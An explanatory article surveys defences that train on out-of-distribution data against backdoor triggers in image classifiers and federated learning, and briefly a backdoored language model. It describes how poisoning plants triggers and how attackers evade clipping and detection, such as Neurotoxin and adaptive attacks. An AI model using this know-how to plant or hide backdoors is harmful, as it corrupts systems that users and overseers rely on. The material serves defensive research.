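# Training on out-of-distribution data as a defence against backdoor triggers

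## Backdoors, triggers and out-of-distribution data

A backdoor is a learned association that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern or feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. In one family of defences, whoever trains the model adds out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which are samples unrelated to the model's task, such as handwritten letters when training a classifier for animals and vehicles. The aim is to prevent the model from learning an unknown trigger, to override the trigger with something the defender has planted, or to make it detectable. Researchers have tested this mostly on small image classifiers, and often in federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data. The results may not apply to larger models or other kinds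 of data.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. Then they trained the network more or less as usual. Because training rewards the network for fitting every sample, it learns both to read digits and to label images with a bright corner pixel as, say, "5". The two behaviours barely conflict, because that corner is always dark in clean images.

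The backdoor was hard to detect by testing the network on clean digits, because its error rate on them was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. With the trigger added, at least 99.91% of digits received the attacker's label. Some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present.

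The digit attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, but that is a lot of data to corrupt. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that needed far less. In a face-recognition system trained on a dataset of about 600,000 images, around 50 poisoned samples were enough to make the system give more than 90% of triggered inputs the target label, the class the attacker chose. The attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data.

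Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish poisoning attacks that only manipulate training data from backdoor attacks, which also need a trigger at test time.

### Four kinds of trigger

The corner pixel is a **pixel-pattern** trigger, a fixed mark placed over part of the image. This kind of trigger also works on physical objects. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

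A **blended** trigger spreads over the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern $k$, either a Hello Kitty picture or random noise, into an image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. An attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the poisoned samples, where a person might notice the pattern, and a larger one at test time, when a stronger pattern works more reliably.

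**Semantic** triggers are features of the scene itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model that classifies every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Nobody has to edit the image at test time, so an innocent user's photograph can set off the backdoor. The distinction between semantic and artificial triggers has since become less clear. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to people, so that the artificial trigger looks like part of the scene.

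The last kind, the **edge-case** trigger, uses whole images that are unusual but real. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) backdoors a classifier by labelling photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". Its formal definition requires every such input to have a probability of at most $p$ under the task's input distribution, for some small $p > 0$. Clean training data contain few or no similar images, so little in them contradicts the false label.

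A defender generally knows neither which of these an attacker will use nor which label the attacker is aiming at.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are samples that do not come from the distribution of the main task, so the same image can be OOD for one task but not for another. In practice, researchers in this area identify OOD data by comparing labels. *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), a defence for federated learning, requires that the true classes of the OOD samples do not overlap with the classes of the task.

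Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, trucks, birds and frogs. Three common sources of OOD data for it are:

- CIFAR-100, a sister collection of similar photographs in a hundred other classes;
- EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters;
- random noise, which has no true class at all.

Which dataset counts as OOD depends on the classifier's task. *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), another federated defence, used greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data for an EMNIST classifier. Datasets with separate labels can still look similar. CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, which look much more like CIFAR-10's trucks than handwritten letters do.

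None of the task's labels is correct for an OOD sample, so the defender has to assign one at random or by a fixed rule. The resulting association between samples and labels is an OOD mapping. Its labels have no inherent meaning. Li and colleagues point out that the same output "0" can stand for the digit zero in EMNIST and for "airplane" in CIFAR-10.

Li and Dai treat all triggered images as OOD relative to clean samples of the target class, which is why they expect unrelated OOD data to interact with an unknown trigger. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs of zero probability from their edge cases, reasoning that truly OOD inputs are easier to detect. The two positions are compatible because Li and Dai compare images with the target class, while Wang and colleagues consider the whole input distribution. A Southwest plane is an airplane, so it belongs to the CIFAR-10 task by the label test,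 but it is OOD relative to clean images of trucks. The label test cannot settle whether a network handles a plane placed among trucks at all like a random letter, which is an empirical question.

### What the defender controls

In centralised training, one party holds the data and runs the whole process. A defender in that position can mix OOD samples with real task data, choose the optimiser, and check accuracy during training. This assumes that the trainer is honest and that someone else has poisoned the data, as in the face-recognition attack. Gu and colleagues considered a different case, in which the user outsources training to the attacker, so a defence that operates during training would not help the user.

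Federated learning leaves the defender with much less. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it for data such as photographs and typed messages, which stay on people's phones. In each round $t$ a server sends the current global model, with weights $w^t$, to a random set $S_t$ of clients. Client $k$ trains the model on its own $n_k$ samples and sends back new weights $w_k$. The server then computes

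$$w^{t+1} = w^t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_k - w^t)$$

where $n$ is the total number of samples held by the selected clients. The difference $w_k - w^t$ is the client's update. This procedure is federated averaging. Some of the defence papers simplify it and give every selected client equal weight. They typically simulate 100 clients and select 10 per round, so one malicious client then supplies a tenth of the average.

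According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who compromises a client controls its data, its training procedure and the weights it submits, but not the averaging or the other clients. In the usual threat model, the server has no data from the task's distribution and no control over local training. It can alter the global model before sending it out, examine the updates clients return, and decide how to average them. However, some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server, so a defence that inspects updates one at a time cannot be used with them.

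**Norm clipping.** Averaging has an obvious weakness. An attacker can multiply its update by $n/n_k$, which cancels its weight in the formula. Near the end of training honest updates are close to zero, so the new global model is then approximately the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 100% success on the backdoor task with one attacker selected in one round. Norm clipping limits this by shrinking any update $\Delta_k$ whose length exceeds a bound $c$:

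$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / c)}$$

*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a third federated defence, sets the bound $c$ to the average length of the updates received in that round. If nine honest updates have length 1 and the attacker's has length 10, the bound is 1.9, which reduces the attacker's update from ten times the length of an honest one to nearly twice.

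Clipping gives little protection against an attacker who poisons the model over many rounds. The attacker can keep each update small by using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly pulls the poisoned model back to within a set distance of a reference model. Dai and colleagues found that, with adaptive clipping as the only protection, a blended backdoor trained this way succeeded on 78.7% of triggered inputs after 600 rounds of poisoning.

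Client data are uneven because one person's photographs are not a fair sample of everyone's. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and simulate them by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter, also written $\alpha$ but unrelated to the blend ratio, controls how uneven the data are. A value of 0.9 is mild, while 0.2 or 0.3 is severe. Uneven data make honest clients' updates differ greatly from one another. In a CIFAR-10 simulation at 0.3, Li and colleagues found that the malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones. Defences that look for outliers tended to flag honest clients with large updates instead.

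Many image networks use batch normalisation to rescale their internal signals. During training, each batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of the mean and variance for use after training. Because these averages depend on the training data, training on handwritten letters shifts them away from the values that suit photographs.

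The shift can make a backdoor look weaker than it is. Li and Dai planted one backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, then switched to poisoning with a second that had the same target label. The first backdoor seemed to fade, but much of it was still there when they restored the statistics saved just before the switch. Federated OOD defences therefore save the statistics before training on OOD data and restore them before sending the model to clients.

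### Reading the results

Four measures recur. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, and main-task accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs. For methods that screen updates, the true positive rate is the share of malicious updates flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of benign updates flagged.

An experiment by Li and Dai shows why one number is not enough to evaluate a defence. They tested FLAME, which filters updates by comparing their parameters, against one attacker among ten clients per round, with severely uneven data. When the attacker trained at a low learning rate, FLAME had a true positive rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 44.2%. It discarded about four of the nine honest updates in each round and admitted every malicious one, and attack success reached 83.0%. At a higher learning rate, FLAME caught every malicious update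 and attack success fell to 13.0%, but it still flagged a third of the honest updates.

The abbreviation "BA" stands for backdoor accuracy (the attack success rate) in *BackdoorIndicator* and *TrojanDam*, but for benign accuracy (main-task accuracy) in *Coward*. The defender therefore wants a low BA in the first two papers and a high BA in the third.

Attack success rates are not strictly comparable across papers. Li and Dai measure the rate when the attacker stops poisoning, whereas Dai and colleagues average it over the last 20 rounds. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85. If the triggered test images include some that truly belong to the target class, even a ten-class model with no backdoor can score about 10%.

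### Three aims

Training on out-of-distribution (OOD) data can serve three purposes. One is to suppress the backdoor as it forms, which Dai and colleagues do by training OOD mappings into parts of the network that only an attacker would otherwise use. The defender does not need to know who the attacker is, or whether there is one, and judges the result by attack success rate and main-task accuracy.

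Another approach is to override the backdoor. The defender accepts that the model may learn the attacker's association, and trains in a defensive trigger that is meant to prevail when both triggers are present. To test this, the defender checks what the model outputs on an input that contains both.

The remaining aim is to detect who is planting the backdoor, which makes sense only where separate parties submit updates. The server plants an OOD task in the global model and checks how well each returned model still performs it. Li and Dai use this method, as do Li and colleagues, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions when the task survives. True and false positive rates measure how well the server screens updates. Attack success rate still matters, because any malicious update the server misses goes into the average, and the effect can build up over hundreds of rounds.

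## Why training on unrelated data can affect an unknown trigger

A defender who adds handwritten letters to the training of a photograph classifier does not know what the attacker's trigger looks like. The letters can help only if they and the trigger depend on something in common inside the network, so that training on the letters changes how the network responds to the trigger. Li and Dai think the common element is the network's internal representation, in which triggers and other unfamiliar data are close together. Dai and colleagues also argue that backdoors end up in weights that the main task hardly uses. Both explanations rest on experiments, and Li and Dai leave a theoretical account to future work.

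### The premise that triggered inputs are out-of-distribution

Most of an image classifier's layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns those features into a label. Images that the network treats alike lie close together in the space of possible features, known as feature space or latent space.

Li and Dai start from the claim that backdoor samples are OOD relative to genuine samples of the target class. Suppose an attacker adds a bright corner pixel to pictures of frogs and labels them "airplane". The poisoning leaves the network's mapping from real airplanes to "airplane" intact and adds an OOD mapping from frogs with a bright pixel to the same label. Once the attacker stops poisoning the data, clean training reinforces only the mapping from real airplanes, and the OOD mapping gradually fades. Training the network to label other OOD inputs "airplane"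 should slow this fading, even if those inputs look nothing like a frog with a bright pixel.

Taken literally, the claim that triggered images are OOD relative to the target class is too weak to support a defence. If the target class is airplanes, every clean CIFAR-10 image from the other nine classes is also OOD, so this property cannot explain why a trigger would be related to handwritten letters. The defence needs the stronger claim that triggered images and unrelated images share part of feature space. Li and colleagues make this claim in *Coward*, describing triggers as typically lying in a shared OOD region. The main evidence for it comes from planting two backdoors in the same network, one after the other.

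### Two backdoors in one network

Li and Dai trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 in a centralised setting. Backdoor A had a semantic trigger, cars in front of vertically striped walls. Backdoor B used a pixel pattern and had the same target label. Li and Dai mixed the images for A into the training data for a while, then replaced them with the images for B. In a control run, they removed the images for A without replacing them. They then tracked how often A still worked.

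A declined towards zero in both runs when measured in the usual way, and B seemed to make little difference. When Li and Dai restored the batch-normalisation statistics from before the switch, A held up well in the run with B but faded quickly in the control run. Restoring the statistics did not change the trained weights, so the weights in the run with B must have retained much of A.

They report this result for a single pair of backdoors, and they caution in a footnote that the observations motivated their design and may not hold for arbitrary combinations. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the observations hold whenever someone attempts a backdoor, for any distribution of client data, but the narrower claim in the footnote is safer to rely on.

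Li and colleagues found the opposite effect when the target labels differed. They also used CIFAR-10, a ResNet and centralised training, and they switched the batch-normalisation statistics as Li and Dai had done. The first backdoor used WaNet, a trigger that subtly warps the whole image, and targeted class 1. The second used a pixel pattern and targeted class 0. As the model learned the second backdoor, the attack success rate of the first fell steadily.

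Some decline was expected, because networks lose behaviour that they are no longer trained on. Li and colleagues therefore also tried ordinary fine-tuning, without a second backdoor. This weakened the first backdoor too, but clearly less. They call the additional loss with a second backdoor a "collision effect", and use "coexistence effect" for the preservation that Li and Dai observed.

They then repeated the experiment with an OOD task in place of the second backdoor. The task used handwritten MNIST digits, some of which carried a trigger and were labelled as class 8. This version is closer to a real defender's situation because the defender's task used no CIFAR-10 photographs. The OOD task and the backdoor collided whether or not the team switched the batch-normalisation statistics, but without the switch the team could not distinguish the effect of planting a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning.

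The idea of a shared region would explain both effects, with the target label determining which one occurs. If both backdoors map that region to "airplane", training the second reinforces what the network learned from the first, but if the second maps it to "truck", training it overwrites the earlier association.

The two experiments differ in their triggers as well as their labels, so comparing them does not isolate the label's effect. Li and Dai paired a pixel pattern with a semantic trigger, while Li and colleagues paired one with a warp. A cleaner test would use the same two triggers in both runs and change only the label of the second trigger.

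Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report a related result for a language model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it begin its answers with an extra word. They planted two more triggers, both leading to a different fixed response. In the model's final layer, inputs with the new triggers clustered with inputs carrying the original one, away from ordinary text. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the new response overwrites the attacker's, which resembles the collision in image classifiers. The overwriting was incomplete until they added a loss term that pulled the representations of the planted triggers together.

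The clustering is weaker evidence for a shared region than it looks. The final layer's state largely determines the output, so inputs that now produce the same response would tend to lie close together there anyway. Lin and colleagues found no such simple pattern in a middle layer.

### What 800 random labels do to one backdoor

Because the defender does not know the attacker's target label, Li and Dai label each OOD image uniformly at random. With their default of 800 images and ten classes, each label goes to about 80 images, with a standard deviation of about eight.

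If the attacker's target is "airplane", about 80 of the 800 OOD images have that label and about 720 have other labels (with 100 classes, the split would be about 8 to 792). Under the shared-region account, the 80 should help preserve the backdoor, while the 720 should weaken it. Conversely, if an attacker trains a backdoor into a network that has already learned the 800 labels, the network should retain the 80 "airplane" labels better than the rest. The same OOD data could therefore suppress a backdoor or reveal one.

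A ratio of nine to one makes the opposition look stronger than it is, because the 720 images do not all pull in the same direction. They are spread over nine labels, with about 80 for each. An idealised calculation shows why this matters. Suppose there are also 100 triggered images labelled "airplane", and the network cannot tell them from the OOD images at all, so it has to make the same prediction for all 900. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest when the predicted probability of each label equals its share of the samples:

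$$P(\text{airplane}) = \frac{100 + 80}{900} = 20\%, \qquad P(\text{each other label}) = \frac{80}{900} \approx 8.9\%$$

"Airplane" is still the most likely label. What the OOD data have done is reduce the network's confidence in it from 100% to 20%.

That could be enough to stop the trigger from working, because a frog with a bright pixel still looks like a frog. To change the label, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, suggest that this is why backdoored networks learn an excessively strong signal for the trigger. If the signal is weaker, the frog's own features are more likely to determine the label.

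The defender could instead give every OOD image the same label, say "truck". In the idealised case the network would then predict "truck" with 89% probability and "airplane" with 11%, so the defender's label would replace the attacker's. But a defender choosing one of ten labels at random has a one in ten chance of picking the attacker's target and reinforcing the backdoor.

Real networks can at least partly distinguish letters from frogs that have a bright pixel, so the true effect should be smaller than these figures. If a network separated the two completely, training on the letters would not dilute the trigger at all.

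### Spare capacity

The other explanation, which Dai and colleagues argue for, is that backdoors are stored in parameters that honest updates rarely change, which they call redundant neurons. Neural networks have far more weights than their main task needs, and Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers removed many of them with little loss of accuracy. Most of the change in an honest update falls on a small share of the weights, while the rest barely move. Storing a backdoor in these rarely updated parameters would explain how a network can learn it without losing accuracy on its main task. The explanation also fits the observation by Gu and colleagues that some groups of neurons in their traffic-sign network activated only when the trigger was present.

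In federated learning, spare capacity gives an attacker a further advantage. When the updates of ten clients are averaged equally, one malicious client can make only a small change to any parameter in one round. The nine honest clients can reverse that change if they are also training the parameter, but otherwise it stays and the attacker can add to it in the next round.

To test this, Dai and colleagues used Neurotoxin, an existing attack that keeps the backdoor out of the parameters that honest training changes most. They compared it with plain poisoned training in simulated federated learning, with a pixel-pattern trigger and one malicious client in every round from round 800. By round 880, Neurotoxin reached an attack success rate of 66.4%, more than twice that of plain poisoned training. Success also rose as the attack avoided a larger share of the parameters.

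The comparison is good evidence that conflict with honest updates slows a backdoor down, but weaker evidence about which weights a backdoor ends up using. The version that reached 66.4% avoided only the 10% of parameters that honest training changes most, so it could use the other 90% and need not have been confined to a small set of idle weights. The experiment also depends on averaging separate updates, which does not happen in centralised training, although clean and poisoned samples can still push the same weight in different directions there.

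If backdoors need spare capacity, a defender can try to fill it first. Training on out-of-distribution (OOD) data with random labels could plausibly do this, because the features that distinguish airplanes from frogs are of little use for learning to label one arbitrary letter "truck" and another "bird". Dai and colleagues did find larger gradients on many parameters after training on a mixture of OOD and main-task data.

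The two explanations differ over the importance of the label. If backdoors only competed for spare weights, a second backdoor should displace the first whatever its target label. Li and Dai found that the second preserved the first when their target labels matched, so competition for space cannot fully explain the result. The shared-region account does not explain why Neurotoxin should benefit from avoiding parameters that the main task updates often. The explanations are compatible, however, since the weights that respond to unfamiliar inputs may be largely the ones that the main task rarely updates. Dai and colleagues rely on both, and cite Li and Dai's premise as their reason for choosing OOD data.

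### Whether triggered images lie apart from clean ones

A shared OOD region can exist only if triggered images are separate from the clean images of the target class. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. Qi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with six existing attacks and two of their own. Each attack used 150 poisoned samples with the target label.

They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form more distinct clusters. They also ran SPECTRE, a defence that looks for a suspicious cluster in feature space and deletes that cluster's samples from the training set.

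| Attack | Silhouette score | Poisoned samples SPECTRE removed | Attack success rate with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 0.47 | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Trigger that varies with the input | 0.44 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Invisible, different for each image | 0.39 | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Works only on one source class | 0.29 | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 96.4% | 89.0% |
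| Adaptive blended | 0.11 | 6.9% | 76.5% |
| Adaptive pixel pattern | 0.09 | 0.0% | 97.5% |

Clean-label samples separated from clean ones more distinctly than blended samples did, even though clean-label attacks look like a counterexample to the premise. In these attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class. A poisoned image might show a real airplane and have the correct label "airplane", so it is not OOD judged by its label.

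Qi and colleagues offer an explanation of separation that would cover this case. A network may learn the trigger as a shortcut, a separate rule that does not use the features of real airplanes. The premise is also easier to defend once the model is in use, because the attacker then puts the trigger on images of frogs and trucks, which are OOD relative to airplanes regardless of which images were used in training.

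The adaptive attacks are a more serious problem. Qi and colleagues left some of the triggered training images with their correct labels, so the network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the picture to predict the label. They also varied and weakened the trigger during training. The separation between poisoned and clean images dropped sharply, and SPECTRE removed almost none of the poisoned images, while main-task accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. So although most common backdoors separate from clean data, an attacker can design one that separates much less.

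*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and lists latent separability among the assumptions that an informed attacker can violate. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes attacks in which triggered inputs fall within the target class's region of feature space.

OOD training might still work against these adaptive attacks, even though SPECTRE failed. SPECTRE has to pick out a distinct cluster, whereas OOD training might need only a partial overlap between the trigger and the OOD data. Some difference between poisoned and clean samples also remained when Qi and colleagues fitted a boundary knowing which samples were poisoned. The disguise weakened as the number of poisoned samples increased, and was much less effective with 1,000.

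The objection is strongest in federated learning, where a malicious client controls the training of its own local model. Qi and colleagues note that attackers with this control have made poisoned and clean samples indistinguishable in feature space.

### Whether triggers and OOD data overlap

The shared-region account requires triggered images and unrelated images to lie close to each other as well as far from clean images. Distance from clean images doesn't guarantee that closeness, because a triggered frog and a handwritten letter could both lie far from the airplanes and equally far from each other.

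One piece of evidence that they are close comes from *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). Adding attackers' triggers to OOD images, such as random noise, raised backdoored classifiers' confidence far more than a clean classifier's, regardless of the trigger pattern. A backdoor can evidently work without a genuine photograph. The paper attributes the effect to "blind spots", regions where a backdoored network mistakes OOD inputs for ordinary ones.

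Mirzaei and colleagues' method for finding backdoored models does not require the trigger. It makes small, optimised changes to OOD images to raise the classifier's confidence, then measures the rise. A large rise suggests a backdoor. The method was right about 79.4% of the time without any of the model's training data, and 90.7% with a small clean sample. These results suggest that OOD images lie near the regions a backdoor creates. The results do not show that unmodified OOD images lie inside those regions, because Mirzaei and colleagues had to add a trigger or an optimised change first.

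Li and colleagues came closer to showing a direct overlap. They gave plain handwritten characters to the local models of clients training a CIFAR-10 classifier, without first planting any OOD task. The malicious client's model gave the characters the attacker's target label at a high rate, although none carried the trigger. However, some honest clients' models also classified nearly all the characters assigned to a certain class as that class. Neural networks are often confident about unfamiliar inputs for reasons unrelated to backdoors, so the malicious client's result is suggestive at best.

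There is also evidence that a backdoor can respond to a very narrow set of inputs. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3×3-pixel trigger. When they moved the trigger by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Dimming the trigger also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not. If the backdoor responded to a broad range of unfamiliar inputs, a slightly displaced trigger should still have worked. A handwritten letter differs from the original trigger much more than a displaced copy does.

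These findings may be compatible, because training on a letter can change weights that the trigger relies on even if the letter does not activate the backdoor. Striped walls and pixel patterns look very different, yet in Li and Dai's experiment, training on one preserved the response to the other. The amount of interference probably depends on both the trigger and the OOD data, so a defender cannot assume that letters that weaken one backdoor will weaken another.

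## What OOD samples change inside a centrally trained model

Few researchers have directly tested how OOD data affects backdoors in centralised training, although the effect should be easiest to test there because no other parties contribute updates. Most centralised work on training with OOD data had other aims, such as recognising unfamiliar inputs. Dai and colleagues were studying backdoors, but in their centralised experiment they measured gradients instead of attack success.

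### Uniform labels and random labels

One way to label an OOD image is to spread the label evenly over all the classes. In a ten-class classifier the target is then 10% for each class, so the network learns to be unsure about such images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used this method, which they called outlier exposure, to help classifiers recognise inputs that belong to none of their classes. They took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it to minimise

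$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{OOD}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log f_j(x')\Big]$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$, and $k$ is the number of classes. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on task data. The second term is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Its weight is $\lambda$, which was 0.5 in the image experiments.

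After this training, a low top probability is a better sign that an input is OOD. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with web photographs as outliers, then tested it on other kinds of OOD input. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, the share of ordinary images wrongly flagged as OOD fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

Later work has found limits to the method. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the benchmark's previous version used overlapping classes for OOD training and OOD testing, which made detection trivially easy. With the overlap removed, no detection method performed best on every dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by over 10% on images that belonged to the task's classes but looked different from the training images.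 According to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), detectors trained this way tend to learn the differences between two datasets, so they may fail on OOD inputs from a third. Performance can also be modest when the task images and the outliers come from the same collection. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which used 100 ImageNet classes as the task and 800 others as the outliers, outlier exposure had a false positive rate of 69.17% at the same 95% setting.

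Learning the differences between datasets is a problem for backdoor defences too. A network that learns to recognise handwritten letters and give them low-confidence predictions satisfies the second term of the loss without changing how it classifies a frog with a bright corner pixel.

The other way is to draw task labels at random, as Li and Dai do, but to keep drawing new ones as training goes on. A letter G might be a "truck" in one pass through the data and a "bird" in the next. This looks very different from a uniform label, but the two have the same effect on average. If the label $j$ is drawn uniformly, the expected loss on an OOD image $x'$ is

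$$\mathbb{E}_{j}\big[-\log f_j(x')\big] = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log f_j(x')$$

which is exactly the loss in outlier exposure. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, prove the corresponding result for the gradients. Random labels push the network in a different direction at each step, and only the average of those pushes matches outlier exposure.

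This holds only if the labels keep changing. If each letter keeps its first random label, a large network can eventually memorise the whole list. Refreshing the labels prevents the network from ever fully learning the task.

Wei and colleagues were trying to protect classifiers from accidental labelling errors, which resemble poisoning in that some training images have false labels. They gave 40% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels. Test accuracy was 77.87% with ordinary training, 78.12% with outlier exposure and 86.29% with refreshed random labels. Since the two OOD methods have the same average gradient, Wei and colleagues credit the difference to the randomness, which they think steers training towards more stable solutions. They also suggest that the impossible task of fitting the refreshed labels uses up capacity that the network would otherwise spend on memorising wrong labels.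 Dai and colleagues make much the same argument about backdoors.

The benefit probably does not carry over to backdoors. Accidental errors follow no simple rule, so a network has to memorise them more or less one by one, and anything that slows memorisation helps. A trigger is a single rule that covers every poisoned image, so learning it should take far less capacity. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition, which succeeded with about 50 poisoned samples.

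### Features that OOD data share with the task

*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) gives a more specific account of what uniform labels do. It studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a normal network misclassifies them. Unlike a backdoor, this attack needs no access to the training data. It exploits features that the network relies on even though they are only weakly related to the true class.

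The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer alters each training image in the most damaging way allowed and trains on the result. Lee and colleagues filled half of each batch with OOD images, altered them in the same way and gave them uniform labels.

Their theory concerns a simple two-class model with fixed features and a single layer of weights. One feature is robust, meaning that it is strongly related to the class. The others are non-robust. OOD images lack the robust feature but contain the non-robust ones, with a strength $\eta$, and the attacker can push each non-robust feature further by an amount $\delta$. With a target of 50% for each class, the expected gradients of the loss are roughly

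$$\text{non-robust weight: } \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta + \delta), \qquad \text{robust weight: } \tfrac{1}{2}\delta$$

when the robust weight is positive. Training moves weights against the gradient, so both kinds shrink, but the non-robust ones shrink faster. The real task data then have to keep the robust weight from fading as well, which is why the balance between the two losses matters.

The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and measured their accuracy on images altered by three attacks: PGD, which repeatedly changes the image to increase the loss; CW, which uses a different loss; and AutoAttack, which combines several methods.

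| Test images | Adversarial training | With OOD images added |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.48% | 86.63% |
| PGD | 49.92% | 56.77% |
| CW | 50.80% | 52.38% |
| AutoAttack | 48.29% | 49.98% |

These OOD images were varied web photographs, but house numbers, Simpsons characters and pictures of fashion products also helped. Each raised accuracy under a shorter PGD attack from 50.41% to between 53% and 54%. Datasets that people see as unrelated can therefore share features that affect a network's behaviour.

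The gain against CW was much smaller, and giving the OOD images more weight improved results against PGD but worsened them against CW. Lee and colleagues infer that OOD images contain relatively few of the features that CW exploits. They also say it is hard to predict, before trying it, whether an OOD dataset will help with a given task.

A backdoor defender faces a harder version of this problem. In the same kind of model, without the adversarial alterations, the gradient that one OOD image puts on the weight of a trigger feature is

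$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{trigger}}} = \Big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\, z_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the target label and $z_{\text{trigger}}$ is how strongly the image activates the feature. If handwritten letters do not activate it at all, $z_{\text{trigger}}$ is zero and the weight does not move, however many letters the defender adds. This calculation goes beyond what Lee and colleagues tested, but it follows from the form of their model. It suggests that OOD data should work better against a trigger made of common textures than against one that depends on a rare, precisely placed mark.

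The calculation holds the features fixed, however, whereas in a deep network training on letters also changes the layers that compute them.

### Gradients after training on a mixture

Dai and colleagues ran a centralised experiment behind their federated defence, TrojanDam, to examine changes throughout a network. They trained ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 on three datasets of equal size. The first mixed CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, which had random task labels that changed at regular intervals. The second contained only CIFAR-10 images, and the third only OOD images.

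After training all three networks for the same number of iterations, they cleared the stored gradients and recomputed them on the same set of CIFAR-10 images. The size of a parameter's gradient shows how sensitive the loss on those images is to that parameter. If backdoors are stored in rarely updated parameters, the defender wants more parameters to have large gradients, because ordinary training would then update them too.

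Training on the mixture produced larger gradients than training on either kind of data alone. In the two networks trained on one kind, nearly all gradients were below 0.01 and few exceeded 0.02. The network trained on the mixture had fewer than half as many parameters with gradients below 0.0005, and many with gradients above 0.03. Around 800 had a gradient of about 0.07 and over 200 had one of about 0.1, whereas the other two networks had almost none that large.

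Dai and colleagues then varied the number of OOD samples and counted the parameters with gradients above 0.05, which they call active neurons. With 1,000 samples, the count passed 140,000 after 100 rounds of training, more than with any smaller set they tried. But after 30 rounds it was only about 20,000, less than half the count with 300 samples. That delay is a drawback when the server's operator does not know when an attack will start.

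They found a way to get a quicker effect from the smaller set, by training only some of the network's convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that the network slides across an image. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the gradients on a mixture of randomly labelled OOD images and images that stand in for task data.
2. Compute them again on the stand-in images alone.
3. Average the difference over each kernel.
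4. Take the kernels with the largest average difference until they make up 15% of the parameters, and train only those.

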